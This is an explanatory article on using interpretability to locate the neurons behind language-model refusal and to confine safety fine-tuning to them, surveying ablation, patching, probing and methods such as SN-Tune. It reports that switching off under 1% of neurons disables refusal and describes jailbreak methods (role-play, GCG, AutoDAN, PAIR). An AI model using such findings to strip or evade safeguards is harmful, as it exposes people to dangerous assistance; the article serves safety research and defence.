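# Using interpretability findings to guide targeted fine-tuning of language models

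## What does it mean to guide fine-tuning by looking inside the model?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that can already produce text, usually on a small set of examples and for a particular purpose. Developers might fine-tune a model for safety, for example, so that it refuses to help with a burglary or a poisoning. Ordinarily, they collect suitable examples and train on all of them, and the training algorithm determines which of the model's weights change. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Interpretability research studies what happens inside the model between prompt and answer. In interpretability-guided fine-tuning, researchers look for the internal parts on which a behaviour such as refusal depends, then use what they found to decide which weights the training may change or which examples it uses.

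Researchers hope to develop safety training that needs fewer examples, does less damage to the model's other abilities and holds up better when someone disguises a harmful request. Their success depends largely on whether the parts of the model they identify cause the behavior they want to change.

### Layers, neurons, directions and features

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network that turns each token of a text (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several attention heads, and each head, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it, reads from the vectors at the current and earlier positions, gathers information from some of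 them and writes the result to the current position. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector that came in. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer that receives the vector x computes

new x = x + attention(x) + feed-forward(x + attention(x))

This running sum is called the "residual stream". It is convenient for research because researchers can split the final vector into the contributions of individual parts of the model, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of practical uses of interpretability. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. They differ from prompt to prompt, while the weights change only with further training.

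Inside the feed-forward block, a matrix of weights expands the incoming vector into a much longer list of numbers, a simple non-linear function transforms each number, and a second matrix turns the list back into a vector of the original size. Each entry in the long list is a neuron. Its incoming weights determine which patterns activate it, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the residual stream when active. Many recent models also have a third matrix that acts as a gate, which gives each neuron a second set of incoming weights. BERT-base, a small model used in the early work, has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all.

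Papers define "neuron" differently. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), a study of neurons involved in safety behaviour, notes that the term can mean a single dimension of any activation, but counts only those in the feed-forward block. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) also counts each row or column of the attention matrices. A claim that some behaviour depends on "1% of neurons" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was counted.

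Most neurons do not stand for a single concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In superposition, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons because each concept is a pattern spread over many neurons, and the patterns overlap a little. This works as long as few of the concepts are active at once.

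Researchers have not settled how far superposition explains why neurons in real language models have several unrelated roles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in large models as a hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that such neurons also appear in networks with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Some of the overlap may come from words with more than one meaning. A neuron that responds to both lenders and riversides, for example, may simply be responding to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) found that a shared word form consistently produced more overlap than a shared meaning, in models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Whatever the cause, fine-tuning that changes a neuron because of its role in refusal may also change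 its other functions.

Researchers therefore often work with patterns across many neurons. A direction is a vector in the space of activations along which some property varies. The simplest way to find one is to run the model on two sets of prompts, average the activations of each set at a given layer, and subtract:

v = mean(harmful prompts) − mean(harmless prompts)

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activations as it runs pushes them towards the state typical of harmful prompts, and subtracting it pushes them away. All this assumes that the property lies along a straight line. That is not always true, according to *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what interpretability has done for safety.

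A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether the prompt is harmful, from a layer's activations. It leaves the model unchanged. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. To find out whether a neuron or direction matters, researchers have to intervene by setting it to zero, which is called ablation, and observing what changes in the output.

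A feature, in the sense that matters for this topic, comes out of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of a finished model. It rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, which Zhang and colleagues put at 16 to 128 times the number of dimensions in the vector. Training minimises

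‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where x is the original vector, x̂ is the reconstruction, and a lists how strongly each dictionary item is active. The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises activity, so most items stay at zero for any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each item is itself a direction, and people can often tell what it represents from the texts that activate it most. SAEs are expensive, since each layer usually needs its own, and they are imperfect. Some dictionary items never activate at all, small reconstruction errors can add up, and Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18–36% of features still blended different senses of a word.

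### Ordinary fine-tuning and ordinary safety training

Supervised fine-tuning takes a prompt and the response the developer wants, and adjusts the model's weights to make each successive token of that response more probable. In safety training, the prompt is a harmful request and the response is a refusal.

Preference optimisation starts from two responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. The older approach trains a separate reward model on many such comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the model's score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, and measures both against a frozen copy of the starting model. For one pair of responses, the quantity to minimise is

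−log σ( β [ log p(better)/p₀(better) − log p(worse)/p₀(worse) ] )

Here p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the frozen copy, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the copy. In safety training, a refusal is the better response to a harmful request and a helpful answer is the worse one; the reverse is true for a harmless request.

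Either method can train all the weights or a smaller set of added ones. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices. The model adds their product to an original matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, LoRA at rank 4 trains only 32,768 numbers. This saves a lot of memory, but it doesn't make the training targeted, because the product can change every entry of the original matrix and so affect any neuron's weights.

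*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, says safety training should teach a model not to fulfil harmful requests and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round that training. Red teams, who attack the model to test it, then look for jailbreaks that still work. Resisting jailbreaks is harder because a training set holds a finite number of phrasings and an attacker can always invent another.

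### Which weights, and which examples

An internal finding can enter this process through the choice of weights. Zhang and colleagues call this "targeted optimization" and write it as

θ′ = θ + M ⊙ Δθ

where θ stands for the model's weights, Δθ for the change that training would make, and M for a mask that is 1 where change is allowed and 0 elsewhere. Training then balances two goals: the new behaviour on one set of prompts, and unchanged behaviour on another. Their survey includes an example from outside refusal. Chen and colleagues traced a model's habit of agreeing with the user to about 4% of its attention heads, fine-tuned only those heads, and reduced the habit while preserving general reasoning better than standard instruction tuning did. The weak point is the mask. If the chosen weights do not carry the behaviour, Zhang and colleagues warn, training may fall short, shift the behaviour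 to other parts of the model or produce brittle side effects.

The finding can also guide the choice of training examples. A developer might pick texts by the features they activate, or collect the prompts on which the model fails most seriously and build new examples around them. Training data attribution, a related line of research, traces a behaviour back to the training examples that contributed to it. Lee and colleagues found this promising but little used for safety as of 2025. Earlier studies that removed problematic examples and retrained had dealt with small, non-generative models and with problems other than safety.

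Whichever choice a project makes, researchers repeat the same cycle. They find the parts of the model or the prompts linked to a failure, use them to select weights or examples, train, and test again. The test has to cover unrelated abilities as well as the target behaviour, and any remaining failures go into the next round. A convincing result also needs a control that applies the same amount of training to randomly chosen neurons or examples, because the improvement may come from the extra training alone.

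### Two measures that need each other

The standard measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that yield a harmful answer. Suppose a model answers 5 of 100 harmful requests when they are stated directly, an attack success rate of 5%. Testers then rephrase the same requests as role-play, asking the model to speak as a character who would happily explain, and it answers 45. The content of the requests is the same, so the gap of 40 percentage points comes from the disguise. Further training that lowers the direct-request rate to 0% but leaves the role-play rate at 45% does little for safety against anyone who tries role-play after a direct request fails. If the developer trains on role-play prompts and the 45% falls, the model has become more resistant to role-play, but only a held-out attack, of a kind absent from the training, can show whether anything more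 general has changed.

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score of 0% on both tests, even though it is useless. This happens because the attack success rate counts only harmful prompts, where refusing is always right. Evaluations therefore also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Testers usually include harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as questions about how to kill weeds or where to shoot a photo.

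Both figures depend on a judge, now often another model, that decides what counts as a harmful answer or a refusal. Judges can be badly wrong. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained one to rate the harmfulness of answers and found that it also rated answers to ordinary, harmless requests as harmful. They attributed this to training data that contained only hostile questions.

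### Where the idea came from

Interest in particular neurons goes back to work on facts and skills. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) gave BERT sentences to complete, such as one asking for the capital of Ireland. For each neuron, they raised the activation step by step from zero to its normal value and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact, about four per fact. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. A neuron's activity was a poor guide to what it does, since setting a similar number of neurons chosen only for being highly active to zero lowered the probability by just 1.5%.

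In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) did something similar for whole tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They ranked the neurons of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, by how well each one's activation predicted the correct label. On two of the seven tasks, the best single neuron predicted the label correctly about 92% of the time, as accurate as the full model after tuning. Adding random noise to the top-ranked neurons hurt performance on a task far more than adding it to randomly chosen ones. Researchers later applied the same reasoning to refusal when they searched for safety neurons.

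However, a neuron can influence an answer without storing the knowledge behind it. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar and found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", as localised as those found for facts. Suppressing such neurons shifted probabilities but seldom changed which word the model preferred. They also found that edits made with a related weight-editing method often failed to carry over to a reversed statement or a synonym. They called the thesis "at best, an oversimplification". Similarly, a few neurons may control the usual wording of a refusal without containing whatever the model uses to recognise harm.

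Interest in choosing training examples comes from the discovery that a small number can change a model's behavior. Bianchi and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA and Falcon models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on 20,000 general instructions with no deliberate safety content. They added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, mostly refusals. Without these safety examples, 44 of the 50 responses to malicious instructions that they checked by hand were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially, with no visible loss on standard tests of ability. With 2,000, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave exaggerated safety responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The researchers suspected that this happened because the training data contained too few such prompts with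 proper answers.

The form of the examples mattered too. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained on instructions did. Since this small change in grammar weakened the effect, jailbreaks that deliberately disguise a request would probably weaken it further, but Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests. They also chose their harmful questions at random from an existing collection, without looking inside the model. A few hundred random examples therefore already make models considerably safer on direct requests, and any more elaborate way of choosing examples should be compared with that baseline.

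## How are the neurons behind refusal found?

Researchers need to identify the neurons behind refusal before they can confine safety training to them. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) names three ways to find them: removing neurons to see what changes (ablation), comparing activations under two conditions, and training a probe. A probe shows only a correlation between a neuron's higher activity and harmful prompts. Ablation tests whether the neurons are necessary for refusal. Copying their activity into a model that seldom refuses tests whether they are sufficient to cause it.

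### Removing neurons and measuring the change

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, started from models that already refuse most harmful requests. They count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, in the attention blocks as well as the feed-forward blocks. For a neuron N in layer i and a harmful query x, they define

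importance(N, x) = ‖hᵢ(x) with N removed − hᵢ(x)‖₂

where hᵢ(x) is the layer's output, removing N means setting its weights to zero, and the double bars give the size of the difference. A safety neuron is one whose importance reaches a threshold ε on every query in a set X:

safety neurons = { N : importance(N, x) ≥ ε for every x in X }

Removing neurons one at a time would take far too long, so Zhao and colleagues compute the scores in parallel. Removing a feed-forward neuron subtracts exactly its activation times its outgoing weights from the layer's output, and the score is the size of that change. For attention, the scores are approximate. The query and key matrices determine how much weight a head gives each position in the text, and for these matrices the score is the change in that weighting instead of the change in the layer's output.

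The search used 200 harmful prompts. A neuron must pass the test on every prompt to stay on the list, so adding prompts can only shorten it. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, 8,912 neurons remained after 10 prompts, 3,594 after 100 and 2,329 after 200. Increasing the number of prompts to 800 removed only 15 more neurons.

A high score shows that a neuron matters to the layer's output on harmful prompts. A neuron that the model needs for reading any English sentence would also score highly, since the formula includes no harmless prompts. The link to refusal therefore rests on a second step, in which Zhao and colleagues deactivated all the selected neurons together, about 0.5% of the total, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. These are the average attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests:

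| Model | Unchanged | Random neurons removed | Safety neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 4.2% | 6.0% | 87.2% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 19.0% | 21.9% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.6% | 86.5% |

Average scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics fell by only 1 to 3 points. Refusal broke down abruptly once the researchers had removed about 0.3% of the neurons in Llama2 and 0.1% in Mistral.

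This is good evidence that the neurons are necessary for refusal, but the test has weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues scored answers by matching keywords, which cannot distinguish usable instructions from an answer that merely lacks the usual refusal wording. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) studied ten models that process both images and text and found that, in some of them, ablation mainly removed stock refusal phrases. Random neurons are also an easy comparison, because most of them contribute little on any prompt, while the selected neurons were chosen because they contribute a lot.

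A stricter search would discard neurons that matter equally on harmless text. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Transfers Safety?*, using a similar score on attention neurons only. They compared the top 3% of neurons on jailbreak prompts with the top 3% on ordinary prompts and found that the lists overlapped by more than 90%. Masking only the neurons unique to the jailbreak list still raised the attack success rate of Qwen3-8B from 15.6% to 41.5%, while masking random neurons gave 15.4%. So some neurons matter specifically to refusal, but a search without harmless prompts may also pick up many that don't.

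Ablation can also miss neurons that back each other up, because removing one has little visible effect while another does the same job. The study of image-and-text models repeated its search after each removal, and the first round found only 38–78% of the final list. In Qwen2.5-VL, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

### Comparing a model before and after safety training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons whose activity changes when a model learns to be safe. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on ordinary conversations, then used DPO to make a second, safer version of each. Comparing the two versions only makes sense if a given neuron plays the same role in both, so they trained with (IA)³, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a scaling factor for each activation.

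For each prompt, the less safe version writes an answer. Both versions then process the prompt and that same answer, while the researchers record every feed-forward neuron at every token of the answer. The change score of neuron i is the root mean square of the difference:

change(i) = √( mean over answer tokens of (aᵢ before − aᵢ after)² )

Using 200 prompts gave about 40,000 pairs of activations per neuron. Most neurons hardly changed. In Llama2, only 876 of 341,248 had a score above 0.1.

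The score shows where safety training altered the model's activity, and some of those alterations could be side effects. To test cause, Chen and colleagues used what they call dynamic activation patching, which produces an answer one token at a time:

1. Run the safer model on the text so far and store the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the less safe model on the same text, replacing its values for those neurons with the stored ones.
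3. Add the token that the patched model predicts to the text, and start again.

Patching the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores recovered over 90% of the safer model's performance on BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions. These neurons make up 5.7% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. The researchers found no effect when they patched 20,000 random neurons, taking the same number from each layer, so neither the number of patched neurons nor their depth in the model can explain the result. The effect also shrank rapidly for groups of 20,000 neurons further down the ranking.

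*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the later version of the study, gives the 90% figure for several benchmarks. The scores in the 2024 version vary more. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and on a set of jailbreaks gathered online, patching closed 71% to 82% of the gap between the two versions of each model.

In these experiments, the chosen neurons were largely sufficient to transfer safe behaviour from one model to another. The experiments don't show whether the neurons also recognise harm, because at every step they receive values from a safer model that has already processed the whole harmful prompt. Chen and colleagues also used the outgoing weights of the top neurons in Llama2 to look up which words they make more likely, and found food terms, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety. They did not establish how the neurons produce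 their effect.

### Probing for harmful prompts

NeST, short for Neuron-Selective Tuning, needs only one model and a single pass over each prompt. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, give the model equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and record the outputs of the two matrices that expand the vector in each feed-forward block. A harmful prompt may contain just one or two telling words, and an average over all tokens would dilute the reaction to them. They therefore keep each neuron's highest value over the prompt, a step called max-pooling:

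ãᵢ(x) = max over tokens t of aᵢ,ₜ(x)

Next they train a linear probe on these values, separately for each layer:

p(x is harmful) = σ( Σᵢ wᵢ ãᵢ(x) + b )

A large positive weight wᵢ means that strong activity in neuron i makes the probe more confident that the prompt is harmful. The size of the weights varies from layer to layer, so the last step puts them on a common scale:

zᵢ = (wᵢ − mean of the layer's weights) / (standard deviation of the layer's weights)

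NeST selects neurons with a positive weight and a z-score above a threshold, normally 3. Suppose the weights in a layer have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. A neuron with weight 0.07 has a z-score of 0.07 / 0.02 = 3.5, so it is selected at a threshold of 3 but not at 4. A neuron with weight −0.07 is never selected, because its activity counts as evidence that the prompt is harmless. Lower thresholds gave better results, with an average attack success rate after training of 0.54% at a threshold of 2, 1.1% at 3 and 3.7% at 4.

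A relative threshold will pick out some neurons in almost any layer, even one that has nothing to do with refusal. If a layer's weights were normally distributed, about 0.13% of them would be more than three standard deviations above the mean, which is roughly 15 neurons in a layer of 11,008.

The method selects neurons by correlation alone, and the choice of prompts makes the correlation hard to interpret. Behrouzi and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Natural Reasoning, a collection of reasoning questions. These questions differ from requests for bomb-making instructions in subject and style as well as harmfulness, so the probe may pick out neurons that respond to style. Harmless prompts that look dangerous, like those used to measure over-refusal, would make a harder and more informative contrast.

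*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) scores neurons by what they write instead of what they respond to. It multiplies a neuron's activation by its outgoing weights, as in the ablation score, and measures how far the result points along r, the model's refusal direction:

score = a × (w_out · r)

A large positive score means that the neuron pushes the residual stream towards refusal. This score is closer to the behaviour that safety training is meant to change, although it depends on r capturing refusal well.

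### Why the lists differ

The three main methods disagree about how many neurons matter and where they are.

| Study | Units examined | Share selected | Depth | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Rows and columns in attention and feed-forward blocks | About 0.5% of neurons | Refusal depends most on the first 10–16 layers | Necessity |
| Chen and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons | 2.9–5.7% of neurons | Mostly late layers in Llama2 and Mistral, first and last in Gemma | Sufficiency |
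| Behrouzi and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons | About 0.07% of all weights | Spread across layers | Correlation |

The difference in size between the two sets of neurons grows under a common definition of a neuron, so the differing definitions don't explain it. Chen and colleagues' 20,000 neurons are 5.7% of the 352,256 feed-forward neurons in Llama2-7B. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, the same model has about 1.1 million neurons, because the query, key and value matrices each add 4,096 per layer and every feed-forward neuron counts twice, once for its incoming weights and once for its outgoing weights. Half a percent of 1.1 million is about 5,500. In Llama2-7B-Chat, 23% of the selected neurons were in feed-forward blocks, which leaves about 1,260, or 630 without the double counting. That is 0.2% of the feed-forward neurons, compared with Chen and colleagues' 5.7%.

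Most of the difference in size must come from the cutoffs. Chen and colleagues added neurons until patching had recovered most of the safer model's behaviour, while Zhao and colleagues kept only neurons that passed on all 200 prompts. Neither percentage measures how much of a model is devoted to safety.

The definition matters much more for where the neurons are found. Chen and colleagues and Behrouzi and colleagues examined only feed-forward neurons, so they could not have found any in attention. Zhao and colleagues examined both and placed 77% of Llama2's safety neurons in attention, but that figure comes from comparing different kinds of scores and depends on the cut-offs. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, took their cut-offs from Zhao and colleagues' released code. For each prompt, the code keeps the top 1,000 neurons in every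 query, key and value matrix and the top 2,000 in every feed-forward matrix. In Llama2-7B, this keeps 24% of the attention neurons and 18% of the feed-forward neurons per prompt, before applying the rule that a neuron must pass on every prompt.

Attention and feed-forward neurons may also play different roles in refusal. *From Detection to Refusal* points out that feed-forward neurons work on each position separately, so they can only transform or stabilise a safety signal that is already in the residual stream. If attention gathers the evidence that a request is harmful and feed-forward neurons help turn it into a refusal, then the studies have found different stages of one process.

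The disagreement about depth has a similar explanation. Zhao and colleagues removed safety neurons layer by layer, starting from the first layer, and refusal almost disappeared after 10 layers in Llama2 and Mistral and 16 in Llama3. When they started from the last layer, they had to remove nearly all the safety neurons. Later layers build on earlier ones, so this result shows that late neurons cannot make up for the loss of early ones, but not how much late neurons contribute in an intact model. Chen and colleagues measured activity while the model was generating its answer, when late layers have the most direct effect on the next word. NeST cannot settle the question because it standardises each layer separately, which hides differences between layers.

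### Does a second search find the same neurons?

If a list of neurons reflects something real about the model, repeating the search with different random seeds or different harmful prompts should give roughly the same list. Behrouzi and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Across random seeds for the probe, the overlap averaged 76.8%, ranging from 63.3% in Qwen2.5-7B to 90.5% in Llama-3.2-1B. At 76.8%, two lists of 100 neurons share about 87. Across two different sets of harmful prompts, the overlap averaged 90.2%. But the harmless prompts stayed the same in that test, so a probe that had partly learned to recognise reasoning questions would also have given stable results. Chen and colleagues repeated their whole training process with five seeds and found overlaps above 95%.

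Li and colleagues tested Zhao and colleagues' method independently, with less encouraging results. They ran it on ten sets of 200 harmful prompts, which gave ten lists of neurons, and divided the number of neurons on all ten lists by the number on at least one. This ratio was between 0.48 and 0.62 in four models. It is not directly comparable with NeST's figures, because each additional list can lower it but not raise it. When they removed neurons that also mattered for ordinary instructions, the ratio fell to between 0.14 and 0.19, so much of the agreement had come from neurons with general functions.

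Nine of the ten prompt sets came from one collection, and the tenth was the set that Zhao and colleagues had used. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, adding the last of the nine similar sets reduced the overlap by 3.3%, while adding Zhao and colleagues' set last reduced it by 23.7%. The list of neurons evidently depends on the prompts as well as the model. Li and colleagues present this as a finding about consistency and do not dispute that interventions on the selected neurons work. Several different lists could work if many neurons can do the same job, so whether other neurons would serve as well in training is a separate question.

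### Overlap across languages and with helpfulness

Zhao and colleagues also ran their search separately in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. Typically, less than 30% of the safety neurons in one language were also safety neurons in another, and they concluded that safety does not transfer between languages. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, however, Zhang and colleagues masked only the safety neurons that English shared with each of several other languages. In those languages, the average attack success rate rose from 18.1% to 27.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.3% to 40.7% for Llama3.1-8B. Masking random neurons changed either rate by less than half a percentage point. Refusal in those languages therefore relies partly on the neurons they share with English, which may matter more than their small number suggests.

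Chen and colleagues applied their method to models trained to be more helpful and found that about 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness. The safety ranking had much less in common with the rankings for reasoning and for extracting information from text, so the neurons shared by safety and helpfulness are probably not just ones that any further training would change.

Safety and helpfulness require different activity from the neurons they share. When Chen and colleagues copied these neurons' activations from the helpful version of Llama2 into the safe one, its answers became more helpful but also more harmful. Copying in the other direction made answers safer but less helpful, and the same happened in Mistral and Gemma. They offer this as an explanation of the "alignment tax", the loss of usefulness that often accompanies safety training. The overlap also means that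 training only the safety neurons will not by itself protect helpfulness.

### Learning which parts to switch off

All of these methods score neurons by a formula that someone chose in advance. SafeSeek, by Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, instead learns which parts of the model to keep, and can do so for single weights, neurons, attention heads or whole layers. Every unit u gets an adjustable number z and a switch m, which is 1 if sigmoid(z) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The model multiplies the unit's output by its switch. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the z values, to minimise

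KL( full model ‖ switched model ) + λ Σᵤ mᵤ

The first term measures how far the switched model's predictions differ from the full model's. The second penalises every unit left on, which steers the search towards small sets. A switch that jumps from 0 to 1 provides no useful gradient, so Yu and colleagues treat the jump as smooth when they compute the updates. To study refusal, they train two sets of switches together. One should leave a small circuit that refuses harmful requests by itself, and the other should leave a large remainder that complies with them. A further penalty discourages overlap between the two. The search uses 100 examples and takes about half an hour.

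Switching off the remaining components tests whether they are necessary for refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 3.03% of attention heads and 0.79% of feed-forward neurons raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9%. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that the search had not used, the rate rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.7% to 64.2%.

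To test sufficiency, Yu and colleagues left on only 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of feed-forward neurons, and the attack success rate was 0% on both sets of prompts. They conclude that this circuit is enough to enforce safe behaviour. But without a test on harmless requests, the result doesn't rule out a circuit that refuses everything or produces only gibberish. They also switched off a different set of units to test necessity, and a set that passes one test may not pass the other.

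Even when the search procedure is the same, the results depend on how the units are defined. When Yu and colleagues let the search switch off only whole attention heads, it switched off 8.89% of them and the attack success rate reached 60.2%. When it could switch off individual neurons in both attention and feed-forward blocks, the rate reached 96.1% with only 0.32% switched off.

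## How is training confined to the chosen neurons?

A list of neurons is useful for safety training only if the training algorithm can change those neurons and leave the rest of the model alone. The most direct way to do this is gradient masking. In ordinary fine-tuning, the algorithm works out for every weight how a small change would affect the loss, the number that measures how far the model is from the desired responses. These values make up the gradient. The algorithm then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient masking sets the gradient to zero for every weight outside the list before the algorithm takes that step:

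new θ = θ − η (M ⊙ ∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which controls the step size. As before, θ stands for the weights and M is the mask, which is now 1 only for weights that belong to a chosen neuron. Suppose three weights have gradients of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, and only the second belongs to a safety neuron. After masking, the gradients are 0, −0.2 and 0, so only the second weight changes. The model still uses the other two to compute its answers.

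Masking is meant to limit what training can damage. It saves little computation per training step, because the algorithm still has to work backwards through the model to reach the chosen neurons.

### SN-Tune: fifty refusals and a mask

Zhao and colleagues used gradient masking in their method, Safety Neuron Tuning (SN-Tune). They trained only the neurons that their ablation search had selected, about 0.5% of the model's parameters, on 50 documents in which a model refuses a harmful question. The model saw each document once, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Training took two minutes for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four minutes for one with 13 billion.

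They tested each model on harmful requests in four forms. The first was the direct request. GCG adds a string of characters that a gradient-based search has found to make compliance more likely. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts, and in PAIR a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works or runs out of attempts. The "harmful score" is the average of the four attack success rates. These are the percentages before and after SN-Tune:

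| Model | Direct | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 92 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 93 → 3 | 89 → 9 | 93.5 → 3.0 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 30 → 0 | 74 → 4 | 82 → 0 | 76 → 4 | 65.5 → 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36 → 0 | 88 → 6 | 91 → 4 | 68 → 8 | 70.8 → 4.5 |

Zhao and colleagues describe only one scoring rule, the keyword matching from their ablation experiment. It is a particularly weak measure here because the training documents teach the model the same phrases that the rule treats as signs of refusal. A model that opened with an apology and then gave the instructions anyway could count as safe.

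SN-Tune did not reduce general ability, which Zhao and colleagues measured as average accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The average rose from 48.8% to 50.7% in Vicuna and from 58.3% to 59.0% in Mistral. In Llama3 it rose from 67.4% to 70.6%, calculated from the three separate scores (the published average is 68.4%). Most of the Llama3 gain came from GSM8K, which rose from 63.2% to 69.6%. Training on fifty refusals cannot have taught the model arithmetic, and Llama3 without tuning had scored 75.9% on GSM8K in the ablation experiment, compared with 63.2% here, so the test conditions affect this score more than the training did. The results are good evidence that SN-Tune did no obvious harm, but not that it made the models more capable.

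The method also worked on base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or refuse. Their harmful scores fell from 98.8% to 5.3% in Llama2-7B, from 100% to 13.5% in Llama3-8B and from 100% to 13.8% in Mistral-7B. A base model that complies with almost everything has hardly any refusal behaviour for a search to find, so it is unclear in what sense the trained neurons were safety neurons beforehand. They may just have had a large influence on the model's output, which would make almost any new behaviour easy to teach through them.

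Zhao and colleagues compared SN-Tune with circuit breaking, which trains a model to interrupt itself when it begins to produce something harmful, but they did not compare it with unmasked training on the same 50 documents. Bianchi and colleagues had already made models safer with 100 randomly chosen examples and no mask. These experiments therefore do not show how much of SN-Tune's effect comes from the mask and how much from the refusals.

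The mask does not guarantee that the rest of the model will keep working. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama2-7B-Base for 10 epochs instead of one, its harmful score fell to 0%, but its average score on the capability tests also fell, from 29.8% to 0%. After three epochs at a tenth of the usual learning rate, capability was still only 6.8%. Higher learning rates also reduced both scores to zero, while at lower rates the model did not learn to refuse. Changing 0.5% of the parameters is evidently enough to ruin a model. SN-Tune preserves general ability because it combines the mask with very little training.

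### RSN-Tune: avoiding neurons that later training will change

Models are often trained further after safety training. A company may fine-tune a chat model on its own data, and this can weaken refusal even when the data are harmless. Zhao and colleagues suspected that such training changes "foundation neurons", which the model needs for text of every kind, and that some of these are also safety neurons.

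Their second method, RSN-Tune (the R is for "robust"), tries to keep the two apart. They repeat the neuron search on Wikipedia articles instead of harmful prompts to find the foundation neurons, remove these from the list of safety neurons, and apply SN-Tune to what is left. The hope is that later training will mostly leave those neurons alone. To test this, they fine-tuned models on the GSM8K training problems, with and without safety training beforehand:

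| Stage | Llama2-7B-Chat, harmful score | Llama2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | Mistral-7B-Instruct, harmful score | Mistral-7B-Instruct, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mathematics training | 0.0% | 16.8% | 36.0% | 43.7% |
| After mathematics training alone | 41.0% | 26.5% | 79.0% | 63.4% |
| After SN-Tune, then mathematics | 38.0% | 27.2% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| After RSN-Tune, then mathematics | 26.0% | 26.2% | 41.0% | 63.2% |

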